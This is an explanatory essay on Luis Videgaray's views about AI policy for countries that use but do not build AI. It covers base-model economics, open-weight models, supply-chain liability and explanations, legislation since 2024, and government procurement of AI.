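# Luis Videgaray on AI policy for countries that use AI but do not build it

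## Why Videgaray thinks most countries will use AI built elsewhere

Luis Videgaray is a Mexican economist and former cabinet minister who works on AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He focuses on countries that will use AI without building the most capable systems themselves, a group he thinks includes most of the world. He earned a doctorate in economics at MIT in 1998 and served as Mexico's finance minister from 2012 to 2016. He was foreign minister in 2017 and 2018, when he led Mexico's side in the renegotiation of the North American Free Trade Agreement.

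In 2017 Videgaray's ministry brought an initiative to the United Nations to spread knowledge and good practice on AI to poorer countries. In an April 2024 Princeton webinar, he said that he had spoken to an almost empty room and that the proposal failed because the words "artificial intelligence" reminded many at the UN of the Terminator films. Since 2019 he has directed the MIT AI Policy for the World Project. MIT News' *Visiting lecturer to spearhead project exploring the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* quotes him at the launch on the need to think about poor nations that will adopt AI without developing it. In 2023 he also became a partner at the investment firm Affinity, where he leads the AI practice, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Luis Videgaray Caso*.

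### Makers, takers and the layers of AI

Most discussion of the geopolitics of AI concerns the United States and China. In the Princeton talk, Videgaray proposed a second divide, between the "makers" and "takers" of AI, and put most developing countries among the takers. When his host, the economist Markus Brunnermeier, asked whether smaller emerging economies had a special interest in global rules, Videgaray replied that most countries are small for the purposes of AI. That puts many rich countries among the takers, along with poor ones.

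He qualified this by saying that countries are takers mainly in one layer of the technology. His slides for a lecture in Barbados that November show four layers (Videgaray, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

- Training infrastructure: the electricity, chips and computing power that go into creating a model.
- Foundation models, or base models: large, general AI models on which others build products. The slide lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for the United States, and then simply "China".
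- Inference infrastructure: the machines that run a finished model each time somebody asks it something.
- Applications: the products that consumers, companies and governments actually use.

In this scheme, base models are "upstream" and the products built on them are "downstream". A company that sells hiring software, for example, can adapt an existing model instead of training its own, either by fine-tuning it (a short extra round of training on specialised data) or just by writing good instructions for it. The Barbados slides describe base models as increasingly costly and difficult, with few providers, and downstream AI as easier, faster and much less expensive. Videgaray expected an explosion of downstream AI in start-ups, corporations and even governments. His claim is therefore narrower than the word "taker" suggests, since he doubts that many countries will make base models but thinks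 they can build products on them.

### Why base models favour a few suppliers

Videgaray's argument starts with the high cost of training a base model, which the developer pays before it has any users. Serving each additional user costs little. If training costs F and serving one user costs c, the average cost per user with n users is F/n + c, which falls as n grows. Because of this economy of scale, the supplier with the most users can charge the least.

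In 2024, Videgaray expected the next generation of models to cost more than $1 billion each to train. Suppose a model costs $1 billion. A supplier with a billion users would have to recover $1 from each, while a small country that trained the same model for its own five million people would have to recover $200 from each. The foreign supplier could charge each user $50 towards its training costs and still undercut the national model by three quarters. This gap is the reason to buy, but it would also let a supplier without rivals overcharge.

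A rich country could afford to spend $200 per person on a national model once, but the expense would recur. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the base-model market, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted seven updates to OpenAI's GPT-4 in under 20 months, during which the price of a given amount of output fell by 92%. A national model would have to match that pace or fall behind imported models.

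Public estimates of training costs have not yet reached a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run to date, using the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. As of July 2026, that run was estimated to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, though the estimate is quite uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected a billion-dollar run by 2027 if the trend held, so Videgaray's number looks early rather than wrong. Before the final run, developers also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release, so the full cost of development is much higher, as Epoch AI points out elsewhere.

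Besides economies of scale, Videgaray cites network effects. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as a telephone does. This argument is weaker than the one from economies of scale, and he and his colleagues had been more careful about it a year earlier, in a series of posts on how AI reaches the market. He wrote two of the posts with Aspen Hopkins, Andrew Ilyas and Isabella Struckman, joined by Aleksander Madry on one and Sarah Cen on the other.

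The first of the two, *Who will provide AI to the world?* by Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, examines forces that could leave a few companies in control of base models. One is scale. In an ordinary business, such as a toy factory, each extra worker eventually adds less than the one before, which limits how far the biggest firm can pull ahead. AI developers had not reached that limit by 2023, and nobody knew where it was. According to the post, this uncertainty alone favours incumbents, because only companies with a lot of capital can afford to bet on the next, larger model without knowing whether it will pay off.

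Another possible force is a data network effect, where more users generate more data, which improves the model and draws in more users. According to the post, this concentrates a market only if the model learns from its users and improves fast enough for them to notice. Base models did not seem to meet both conditions in 2023, though the post said they might soon. The last force is lock-in. A developer who has tuned an application to one model's quirks finds it expensive to switch. The post concluded that it was "too early to tell" whether the market would be competitive or concentrated.

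Korinek and Vipra are more skeptical about network effects. They observe that one person using ChatGPT gains almost nothing directly when another person joins, and that data from users is not the main source of improvement in models. They do accept that habit keeps users from switching. Network effects are therefore the weakest step in Videgaray's case, but he can do without them because the gap between $1 and $200 comes from fixed costs alone.

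The second post, *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), is about companies that build products on base models. The researchers expect such companies to multiply, since the base model's developer has already done most of the expensive work. But these companies depend on their suppliers. A dominant supplier could raise prices until it had captured its customers' profits, give favoured customers better terms, or launch a rival to their products. It could also change or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with a programming model called Codex. The post describes companies, but a tax office that has built its systems on a foreign model is in much the same position.

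### What the market has looked like since

Early on, outside economists were more confident than Videgaray's group that the market would concentrate. In the first version of their study, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek found that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which a single producer can serve the market more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among less capable models. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model.

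By the revised version of November 2024, that lead was gone. Sixteen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the top two systems would prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI, a company founded in March 2023, had climbed into the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra still kept a version of their warning. Markets for digital platforms also went through years of costly competition before one or two firms were left, and as the cost of a leading model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer producers. Whether the number of producers falls depends on whether the market grows faster than the costs, and they thought that was unclear.

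Fierce competition among AI suppliers does not refute Videgaray, because it affects the price and terms that takers can get but has little effect on who the makers are. Of the four laboratories at the top of Korinek and Vipra's ranking, three were American and the fourth, Google DeepMind, was American and British. Costa Rica is much better off with sixteen rival suppliers than with one, but it is a taker either way. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out that forecasts of large economic gains from AI assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. That access depends largely on open, competitive markets and on users being able to switch cheaply.

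The most recent evidence on concentration comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents such as news reports and press releases, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. After cleaning, the network has 4,520 organisations. The most connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the ties between companies. Their share is higher for chips and computing (about 86%) and for models (about 85%), the two layers where Videgaray's argument would predict the most concentration, and lower for data (71%).

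The numbers should be read with caution because they count reported relationships, not money, and come from an English-language search that began with large model developers and ran from San Francisco. The paper also calculates that the market for models is about as concentrated as one with 28 equally connected companies, which would not trouble most antitrust authorities. It adds that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The paper also reports that concentration is rising. The share held by the top tenth has grown since the end of 2023, but the equivalent number of equal companies has broadly risen too, which suggests that concentration is falling. The map supports the claim that there is a small, busy core with a fast-growing fringe, but not the stronger claim that the market has tipped.

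A ranking by Cen and Gailmard's group complicates the idea of a country that makes AI. The group ranked organisations by how far up the supply chain they sit. Chip and computing firms were at the top, led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The United States, its federal agencies and its armed forces were at the very bottom, alongside India. The American government is a customer, like the government of Barbados, but unlike Barbados it has legal authority over the companies that make AI.

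### Whether open-weight models change the answer

Much of this depends on whether the largest AI models will dominate. In the Princeton talk, Videgaray described two schools of thought. One expected ever larger models, costing more than a billion dollars each, to dominate, and the other pointed to the progress of models that their makers give away. He was inclined to think that very large closed models had an edge, but he called the question open and said the answer would largely decide what role developing countries play.

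The models at issue are mostly "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model, and run them on their own machines. Videgaray used the term "open source", which is a stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

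Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap at the start of December. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day it became available to the first day a public closed model had scored as well on the same index.

| Open-weight model | Maker's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
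| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

A model falls further behind until its developer releases a successor. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be larger.

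Other measurements are similar. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were a little over four months behind, and that closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The gap in cybersecurity is wider, at six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). A government defending its own networks might care more about that gap than about the average. The difference may matter less for ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

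So Videgaray was right in his leaning about who would lead, and the lead has been a matter of months. It has not steadily narrowed. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind this November. The two schools he described have also partly merged. The leading open-weight models come from Amazon and from Moonshot, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, and neither looks much like a cheap alternative to large-scale AI.

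A country that runs Kimi on its own servers is still a taker in Videgaray's sense, because somebody else built the model. But it is a taker on better terms, because nobody can switch off its copy the way OpenAI switched off Codex, sensitive data can stay in the country, and local developers can adapt the model without asking permission. The country still needs chips to run the model, and one estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite gave Nvidia 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. It also has no say over the next version. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and had come late to the field, and business reasons like these can change. Governments can intervene too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against one.

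A harder objection to Videgaray is that a country might be able to build its own model for much less by deliberately staying behind the leaders. Epoch AI reasons that if most of the cost of a leading model goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns from the leaders could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. If that fraction were a tenth, the country of five million in the earlier example would pay $20 a head instead of $200, and a national model would start to look affordable. But the country could also download a model of that standard and pay nothing for the training. Open weights undercut a national model even more than they undercut closed ones, so on cost alone they strengthen his conclusion. Countries that build anyway, as Switzerland has done with a publicly funded model, must have reasons other than saving money.

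The falling price of using AI also supports this view. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of running models at a given level of performance, not counting the cost of training them, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A country content with last year's abilities can therefore have them for a small fraction of last year's price.

A country that downloads an open-weight model gains control over its copy but usually has no supplier to hold accountable for it. This complicates Videgaray's main advice to takers, which is to demand guarantees from the companies whose models they use.

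## What rules a country without its own AI companies can write

A rule on AI works only if it binds someone who can comply with it. Videgaray sees this as a central difficulty for takers, and in the Princeton talk he illustrated it with Costa Rica. A Costa Rican developer builds a product on a base model from the United States, with data from Europe and probably tools from Asia. When a customer in San José uses the product, the model runs on machines in another country. Costa Rica has clear authority over the developer and the customer, but much weaker authority over everyone else involved.

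### Where a country's authority ends

Videgaray and five co-authors later worked out a formal way to describe such arrangements. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, treat a supply chain as a directed graph, written G = (V, E), where V is a set of points (nodes) and E is a set of arrows between them. Each node is a component, such as a model or a dataset. An arrow from one node to another means that somebody used the first to make the second. A component's parents are the nodes with arrows straight into it, and its ancestors are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it. With countries added, the Costa Rican example looks like this:

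```
training data (various) ---> base model (US) ---+

|
                             dataset (Europe) --+--> product (Costa Rica)

|
                             tool (Asia) -------+
```

The product has three parents and four ancestors, all made outside Costa Rica. The graph's arrows show where components come from but not where they run, so the graph leaves out one of Videgaray's points.

The researchers compare AI components to ingredients in a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, which helps explain why blame is hard to assign. Different combinations of base model and fine-tuning can produce the same behaviour, so a court that examined only the finished product could not tell whose contribution had caused a bad decision. The developer usually knows which components it used directly, but not everything that went into them. If the European dataset had also been used to train the American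 model, the product might be overconfident about the cases that appear in both, and the developer would have no reason to look for the problem. And if the American company updates its model, the developer may be unable to restore the old behaviour by changing its own part.

### Guarantees, liability and terms of service

Many governments respond by trying to keep data and computers inside their borders. Videgaray doubts this is efficient, given AI's economies of scale, and would focus instead on the terms under which foreign models enter a country. An audience member at Princeton asked whether Lesotho should spend money on AI regulation or wait and adopt what worked elsewhere. Videgaray answered that a country whose developers will mostly customise existing models should regulate that customisation, and should ask what guarantees companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer to Lesotho's developers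 and people.

Videgaray said small Caribbean islands should probably not write their own AI laws, and that regulating AI in Saint Lucia is very different from regulating it in the United States. But he called ignoring the issue a bad strategy. He said an island government should work out how its economy connects to the AI supply chain, what the suppliers' terms of service contain, how it could enforce those terms, and how to protect local consumers and developers. Markus' Academy's *The Race to Regulate AI* (2024), a written summary of the talk, lists guarantees and clear liability rules as the priority for emerging markets.

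Videgaray did not spell out what a guarantee should contain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which some of his regular co-authors worked on but he did not, separates four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, paying for it, and preventing it. Suppose a farming-advice service in Lesotho starts giving bad advice after its American supplier updates the base model. The supplier could restore the developer's access to the old version, fix the new one, or pay for the lost crops. It could also have promised notice and a trial period before the update. These commitments differ greatly in cost, and a supplier that would refuse to pay for crops might well agree to give notice.

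Liability rules determine who pays for harm when no contract covers it. For a country that uses AI but does not build it, the easiest rule to enforce makes the local company liable to the people it harms, even if a company further up the supply chain was at fault. The local company then has a reason to demand guarantees from its supplier so that it can recover the money. While the European Union's AI Act was being drafted, some people similarly argued for placing duties only on companies at the end of the chain, because they expected business customers to insist on safe models.

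The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, tested this theory by reading the major developers' terms of use. Its paper *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) reported that the terms gave no assurances about quality, reliability or accuracy. The finding is three years old, and large customers can negotiate better terms than the published ones, though a start-up in Lesotho probably can't.

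Without the guarantees, strict local liability protects consumers by putting the risk on local developers, who cannot inspect the components they are liable for. Open-weight models normally come without such guarantees. Videgaray wants more downstream companies in these countries, so he needs the guarantees to accompany the liability rules, because liability alone could discourage those companies.

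### Inputs or outcomes

A country considering AI legislation faces four choices, which Videgaray set out on a slide in Barbados. The first is whether to have binding rules at all. The second is whether to pass one horizontal law for every sector, as the EU did, or vertical laws for sectors such as banking and health care. He thinks horizontal laws attract political attention more easily but vertical ones may have more practical merit, because the risks depend on the setting. The third is whether to create a new regulator, as the EU did, or rely on existing ones, as he expected the United States to do. The fourth, which he calls critical, is whether to regulate the inputs to AI or its outcomes.

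In bank lending, for example, authorities enforcing an input rule check that the data behind a bank's model are clean, balanced and representative, and expect fair decisions to follow. Under an outcome rule, they check whether the bank discriminates, regardless of what kind of AI it used, if any. Videgaray gave the EU as an example of the input approach and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was applying older lending laws to AI, as an example of the outcome approach.

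Videgaray prefers rules about outcomes, mainly because the technology changes too quickly for a legislature to describe it. He also pointed out that nobody, including the developers, fully understands how the largest models work, which makes it hard to regulate their inner workings. AI also has too many uses to list in advance. Scissors are useful in kitchens and operating theatres and can also kill, but instead of a scissors law, countries have laws against murder and rules on medical liability.

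The scissors analogy is weaker than the argument it supports, and Videgaray himself said that AI is much more complex than scissors. A pair of scissors injures one person at a time, but one base model can underlie thousands of products and fail in all of them on the same day, when it is too late for a rule that starts with the outcome. Earlier in the talk, he raised a similar worry that a financial system running on one or two base models might have hidden points of failure. His description of the EU is also too simple, since his own slides show that the AI Act sorts systems by how risky their use is and bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments.

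For takers, though, jurisdiction is another reason to prefer outcome rules. Costa Rica cannot easily inspect training data in California, but its banking supervisor already has the power to inspect the decisions of a bank in San José. Outcome rules also help explain his advice to small islands. Saint Lucia can punish a lender that discriminates by algorithm without having an AI law, as long as its ordinary lending and consumer laws apply however the lender makes its decisions.

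### Why explanations get worse along a supply chain

Sometimes the outcome a law protects is an explanation. Videgaray said that people in many countries have a right to know why a bank turned them down, and that American authorities had told banks that "the algorithm is saying so" is not an acceptable answer. His slides list a right to explanation in Brazil's draft law and in China's rules on recommendation algorithms. The first case study in the 2025 supply-chain paper suggests that this right is hard to honour when several companies contribute to a decision.

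The example is a hiring tool that uses other companies' services to read CVs and reference letters. The researchers use a common kind of explanation, a local linear approximation, which estimates how much a slight change in each of one applicant's details changes the score. The hiring company can do this for its own model but has limited access to its suppliers' models. So each supplier explains its own step, and the company multiplies the explanations using the chain rule from calculus.

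Every one of these explanations is an estimate and contains some error. For a straight chain of d models, the researchers prove that the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

C₃^(d−1) × (error at the top of the chain) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)).

C₃ is larger when the models react strongly to their inputs and when each company's explanation is noisier. C₄ also depends on the noise. If C₃ is 2 and both C₄ and the starting error are 1, the limit is 1 for a single model, 3 for two models and 15 for four. The researchers describe this growth as exponential, but that is true only if C₃ is above 1. If C₃ is below 1, the limit levels off as the chain gets longer.

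They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial applicants, each described by 12 numerical features. They varied the number of steps in the chain and the number of suppliers feeding into each step. In each of 50 trials, they compared the combined explanation for 100 applicants with one that used access to the whole system. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain became longer or wider. Rejected applicants consistently had to change more about themselves to get a different result when they followed the combined explanation than when they followed the one based on the whole system.

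The experiment is very different from a real bank using a large language model, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues conclude that a legislature that requires explanations has two options. It can keep the chain short and narrow, or it can require every upstream company to explain its model accurately, with stricter standards for longer chains. Costa Rica can do the first by itself, for instance by barring banks from using a system for lending if they cannot explain its decisions, but it can do little about the second.

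The bank could also send hundreds or thousands of slightly altered applications through the whole system and see how the answers change. The researchers mention this method but set it aside because of its cost. It would make each decision many times more expensive, but the price of running models has fallen so fast that it may now be affordable for a mortgage, if not for every job application. A supplier's promise to permit such tests and charge less for them would be a small, specific guarantee of the kind Videgaray has in mind.

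### How upstream choices limit local products

At Princeton, Brunnermeier also raised the concern that a few American executives decide which social norms go into a base model. Videgaray agreed that English and Western culture dominate these models, but thought local developers could correct much of this. They can fine-tune the model or use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model draws its answers from documents the developer supplies. The second case study in the 2025 paper gives reason to be less optimistic.

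In the mathematical part, a downstream developer takes over the features that the base model has learned to detect, φ₁ to φ_N, and can change only the weight that each one receives, r₁ to r_N. The upstream company has trained its model so that its output depends very little on some attribute, such as an applicant's sex. The downstream developer wants its product to be nearly independent of a different attribute. The theorem traps the overall size of the weights, ‖r‖, between two limits:

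(ε_v / ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆.

Here ε_p and ε_v measure how much the upstream and downstream models depend on the first attribute, and η_v measures how much the product depends on the second. C₅ and C₆ stand for other properties of the two models. The developer can undo the upstream company's choice by letting ε_v grow, but this raises the lower limit. To pursue its own goal, the developer must make η_v small, which lowers the upper limit. The gap between the limits shrinks, and the product may lose accuracy.

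The researchers checked this on photographs of land birds and water birds. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background, land or water, served as the sensitive attribute. The team trained base models with fairness penalties of different strengths, using three definitions of fairness, and then fine-tuned each model with separate fairness penalties. They repeated the base training 20 times and produced more than 10,000 models. The stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy the downstream models lost to reach a given level of fairness. The upstream company's choice of definition mattered more than the downstream developer's. Using the same definition at both stages brought no consistent benefit.

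The paper does not attribute the problem to fairness itself, since any upstream choice could have such effects. The setup also overstates the problem for some developers, because the team fine-tuned only the last layer of each model. A company with an open-weight model can retrain all of it if it has the money.

Still, the result shows a gap in outcome regulation. A regulator in Costa Rica might set a fairness standard that no local product can meet without becoming too inaccurate to use, because of a decision the base model's developer made in California years before. The local developer would be breaking the rule and could not fix the cause itself. It would have to switch to another base model or get help from its supplier, and getting that help would again depend on bargaining power.

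### What leverage a small market has

Suppose a supplier earns $5 a year from each user, and meeting a country's demand would cost it $1 million a year. If Costa Rica has a million users, the supplier earns $5 million there, so it complies and stays. If Saint Lucia has 50,000, the supplier earns only $250,000 there, so it leaves. A demand that is reasonable for one small country can therefore be self-defeating for another. In the Princeton talk, Videgaray did not name any small country that had obtained guarantees of this kind.

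Other writers are doubtful too. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, points out that users may lack the contractual leverage and technical knowledge to press companies further up the supply chain. Suppliers can reasonably reply that they are only one part of that chain, and regulators struggle to enforce rules across borders. Small customers have even less leverage when they cannot easily switch suppliers. But Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues observe that large business customers can influence suppliers, which suggests that a government may have more influence as a buyer than as a lawmaker.

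Small countries still have some leverage, because a demand that costs the supplier almost nothing is worth meeting even for 50,000 users. The cheapest demands are for things the supplier already provides elsewhere. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them. Once that documentation exists, sending it to a developer in Saint Lucia costs almost nothing.

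Laws in the countries that make AI can help in a similar way. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), laws took effect in California and New York this year that place transparency and safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. If these laws make a model safer, people in Lesotho benefit too. But the two states' attorneys general enforce them, and a farmer in Lesotho has no claim under them. For compensation, Lesotho still needs its own liability rules and a defendant its courts can reach.

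### Who has legislated since 2024

Videgaray described the world's AI laws in April 2024 and again that November. Several of the countries have since moved.

| Jurisdiction | His description in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A comprehensive law, about two years from taking effect | The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. |
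| Brazil | A comprehensive bill inspired by the EU's, not yet law | The Senate passed a version in December 2024. The lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025. |
| India | No AI laws for the time being (April); a "shifting position" (November) | In November 2025 the government issued guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws. |
| South Korea | No intention to regulate | Parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. |
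| California | A bill on the largest models, which failed | A narrower law on transparency is now in effect. |

He was most clearly wrong about South Korea, whose parliament passed a horizontal law eight months after he had listed the country among those with no plans for one. The law also partly solves the Costa Rica problem. It requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in South Korea, so the authorities have somebody to deal with even when the model runs abroad. South Korea can insist on this because it has 50 million people and a big technology market. If Saint Lucia copied the clause, a company might leave rather than comply.

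India's position was unsettled around the time Videgaray described it. In March 2024, a month before his Princeton talk, the government told platforms to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the demand within weeks. The EU's proposed delay supports a different part of his argument. He had called European lawmakers' approach careful and admirable, but said the technology was moving faster than they were and that there were reasons to be pessimistic about whether the law would work.

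### Whether to copy a larger power

In the Princeton talk and the Barbados slides, Videgaray does not recommend that a small country adopt a larger one's law, though doing so could save it most of this work. He noted that Brazil had drawn on the European law but did not hold this up as a model, and he said that countries should not all regulate AI in the same way. When Brunnermeier suggested that countries should experiment and then adopt whatever works best, Videgaray fully agreed, according to the transcript. Countries would then learn from results rather than align with Brussels or Washington in advance. In his Barbados lecture, quoted in the Central Bank of Barbados' *The Future of AI Policy*, he similarly advised countries to keep their policy options open, because experts disagree about where AI is going, and to talk to other countries with the same problems.

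Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) also warns against replicating foreign models, but it proposes more shared rule-making than Videgaray does. It recommends that Latin American countries harmonise their rules to give the region more influence abroad and stop companies from seeking out the countries with the weakest rules. It also recommends national or regional institutes to oversee high-risk systems, but acknowledges that many of these countries lack the people and money to audit AI systems.

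That shortage is a good reason for a small country not to copy the EU. Enforcing the AI Act takes officials who can judge a developer's training data and risk assessments. Most countries do already have a competent bank supervisor, who can judge whether a bank has treated its customers unfairly.

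## How governments can adopt, buy and prepare for AI

Videgaray lists laws, public investment and the government's own use of AI as the three tools of AI policy. He thinks some people overlook the third because they forget how large governments are. A small country has more control over how its government uses AI than over anything its suppliers do. Barbados, for example, can decide how its tax office works but cannot tell OpenAI how to train a model.

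The slides from Videgaray's November 2024 lecture in Barbados end with nine recommendations, most of them about the government itself. They serve three purposes:

- To make decisions under uncertainty, he advised keeping policy flexible, facing trade-offs openly and sharing information with other countries.
- To make the government a competent user of AI, he advised building expertise, experimenting, reforming procurement and modernising data management.
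- To limit harm, he advised preparing for disruption to jobs and acting at once on cybersecurity.

### Flexibility and trade-offs

Videgaray argued for flexibility because some experts expected little progress in the next decade while others expected superhuman AI within a few years. The forecast of little progress has already proved wrong, but the remaining forecasts still differ widely. A flexible government would avoid commitments that make sense under only one forecast, such as a ten-year software contract.

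A government cannot get everything it wants from AI at once, so it has to make trade-offs. More than 100 documents set out principles for AI, and Videgaray said in the Princeton talk that they can include every goal because they are not binding. One of his examples of a real conflict was differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that nobody can pick out one person's record. He said it can worsen bias. Suppose a health ministry adds noise that typically shifts a count by 10. The error is 1% for a group of 1,000 patients but 20% for a group of 50, so the results are least reliable for the smallest minority. The ministry has to decide how much accuracy for that group to give up for privacy.

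### Expertise and experiments in government

Videgaray told leaders in Barbados not to delegate AI to their IT staff. He had explained why in a September 2023 podcast from Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard programme that helps cities use data. Bureaucracies are built to repeat established processes, so they are bad at changing them. Technical staff can install a tool, but changing how the organisation works needs support from a mayor or minister.

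Videgaray described three levels of adoption. At level one, employees use ready-made tools such as ChatGPT, often without guidance, and the organisation mainly needs rules on privacy and security. At level two, which he called "thin customization", the organisation connects a model to some of its own data, for example to run a chatbot for citizens or to answer plain-language questions from its databases. This is quick and fairly cheap. At level three, the organisation redesigns a whole process so that AI helps decision-makers at every stage. He expected level three to bring the greatest benefits, but in 2023 he had not yet seen any examples of it.

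Construction permits, a case Videgaray said he was close to, show what level three might look like. An application contains many documents, and officials must check each against planning rules. Videgaray thinks AI could make this quicker, more transparent and less vulnerable to corruption. An official who can delay an application can ask for a bribe to move it along, which is harder when software has checked the application in minutes and recorded the result.

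The law firm ECIJA's *Artificial intelligence in streamlining building permits* (2025) describes a similar tool in Chile called REVI, developed by the country's construction chamber and its National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). REVI has one assistant that helps municipal officials check applications against the regulations and another that helps applicants prepare them. The article gives the tool's aims but no measured results. It also doesn't address whether officials can trust a tool developed partly by the chamber, which represents the builders whose applications they must judge. A city that adopted REVI would want to test whether it misses violations as well as whether it saves time.

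"Government itself is a great lab; use it," Videgaray said in Barbados. Colombia's technology ministry estimates that about 30% of the country's public bodies have set up innovation labs to experiment with AI, according to *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), a study for the national procurement agency. But tools that work in these experiments won't be used outside the labs if the government cannot buy them.

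### Why ordinary purchasing rules keep out new AI

Videgaray called procurement "the key function" for cities in the podcast, because even New York and London will customise AI that others have built. In Barbados he argued that traditional purchasing rules do not suit AI. The Central Bank of Barbados quotes his example of a government that asks a supplier how many times it has deployed its product in the last ten years, when the answer will be "not many because this technology was invented six months ago".

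Such a rule also favours established suppliers. A start-up in Bridgetown fails automatically, while a large foreign contractor may pass because of its older products, even if it is reselling the same base model that the start-up uses. The rule would hold back the local downstream companies that Videgaray hopes to see.

He would have governments weigh cost, risk and benefit, while also setting standards for ethics and sustainability. Suppose a tax office can buy an established product that costs $2 million and reliably saves $3 million, for a net gain of $1 million. A new AI product costs $1 million. If it works, it saves $6 million, for a net gain of $5 million. If it fails, the office loses the price and spends another $1 million cleaning up. With a probability p of success, the expected gain in millions is

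5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2.

The new product is better on average whenever p is above 3/7, or about 43%. At 60%, its expected gain is $2.2 million, more than twice the established product's, but a ten-year rule would exclude it.

But p is a guess, and the supplier knows much more about it than the tax office does. An official who wants to favour a friend's company can write down a high number, whereas anyone can check whether a company has ten years of installations. This matters in a region where public purchasing is vulnerable to collusion, a problem that prompted a book from SELA (2025), an intergovernmental economic body for Latin America and the Caribbean. Experience rules may also keep out companies that would take the money and disappear.

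They are less useful against the other dangers. Rules that leave only three eligible bidders make it easier for those bidders to fix the price. They also favour incumbents, which can deepen lock-in. The OECD's *Good practices for procuring computers and laptops in Latin America* urges public buyers to understand lock-in risks when they buy computers, and an AI system is harder to replace than a laptop. Buyers can also learn little from a contractor's long record about a base model that another company released recently.

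A trial can supply some of the evidence that a track record would have. In *AI for Government*, a podcast from NASPO, an association of American state purchasing officials, Cari Miller and Gisele Waters recommend small, low-risk pilots, run after the buyer has defined a real problem and checked its data. The two led work on IEEE 3119, a technical standard for buying AI. If a $100,000 pilot reliably showed the tax office whether the new product worked, the office could buy that product if it worked and the established one if it didn't. The expected gain would rise from $2.2 million to $3.3 million. An independent team would have to judge the pilot, because otherwise the official with a friend in the business could bias that judgment too.

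A company that sells AI to a city can usually do little to fix the base model its product is built on. Videgaray therefore advised governments to settle who is liable before spending public money, and to hire more data scientists even though they are buying from outside. The purchase contract is also a natural place for the supplier guarantees he wants.

### Chile's rules for buying AI

Chile's procurement agency, ChileCompra, has a framework of the kind Videgaray recommended. It grew out of an ethical algorithms project that Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez led and the agency joined in 2020. The project produced standard tender terms with ethical requirements for companies that sell services such as fraud detection or user profiling to the state. ChileCompra issued wider guidance in 2023 and replaced it in March 2026 with Directive 44, which the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026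 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) summarises.

The directive covers every method of public purchase but emphasizes most those projects that process personal data, automate decisions or are technically complex. Before starting a purchase, an agency should assemble a team from several disciplines and assess the project's ethical, legal and technical aspects. It can then require algorithm audits, data-protection assessments and security measures in the contract. People affected by a decision should be able to understand it.

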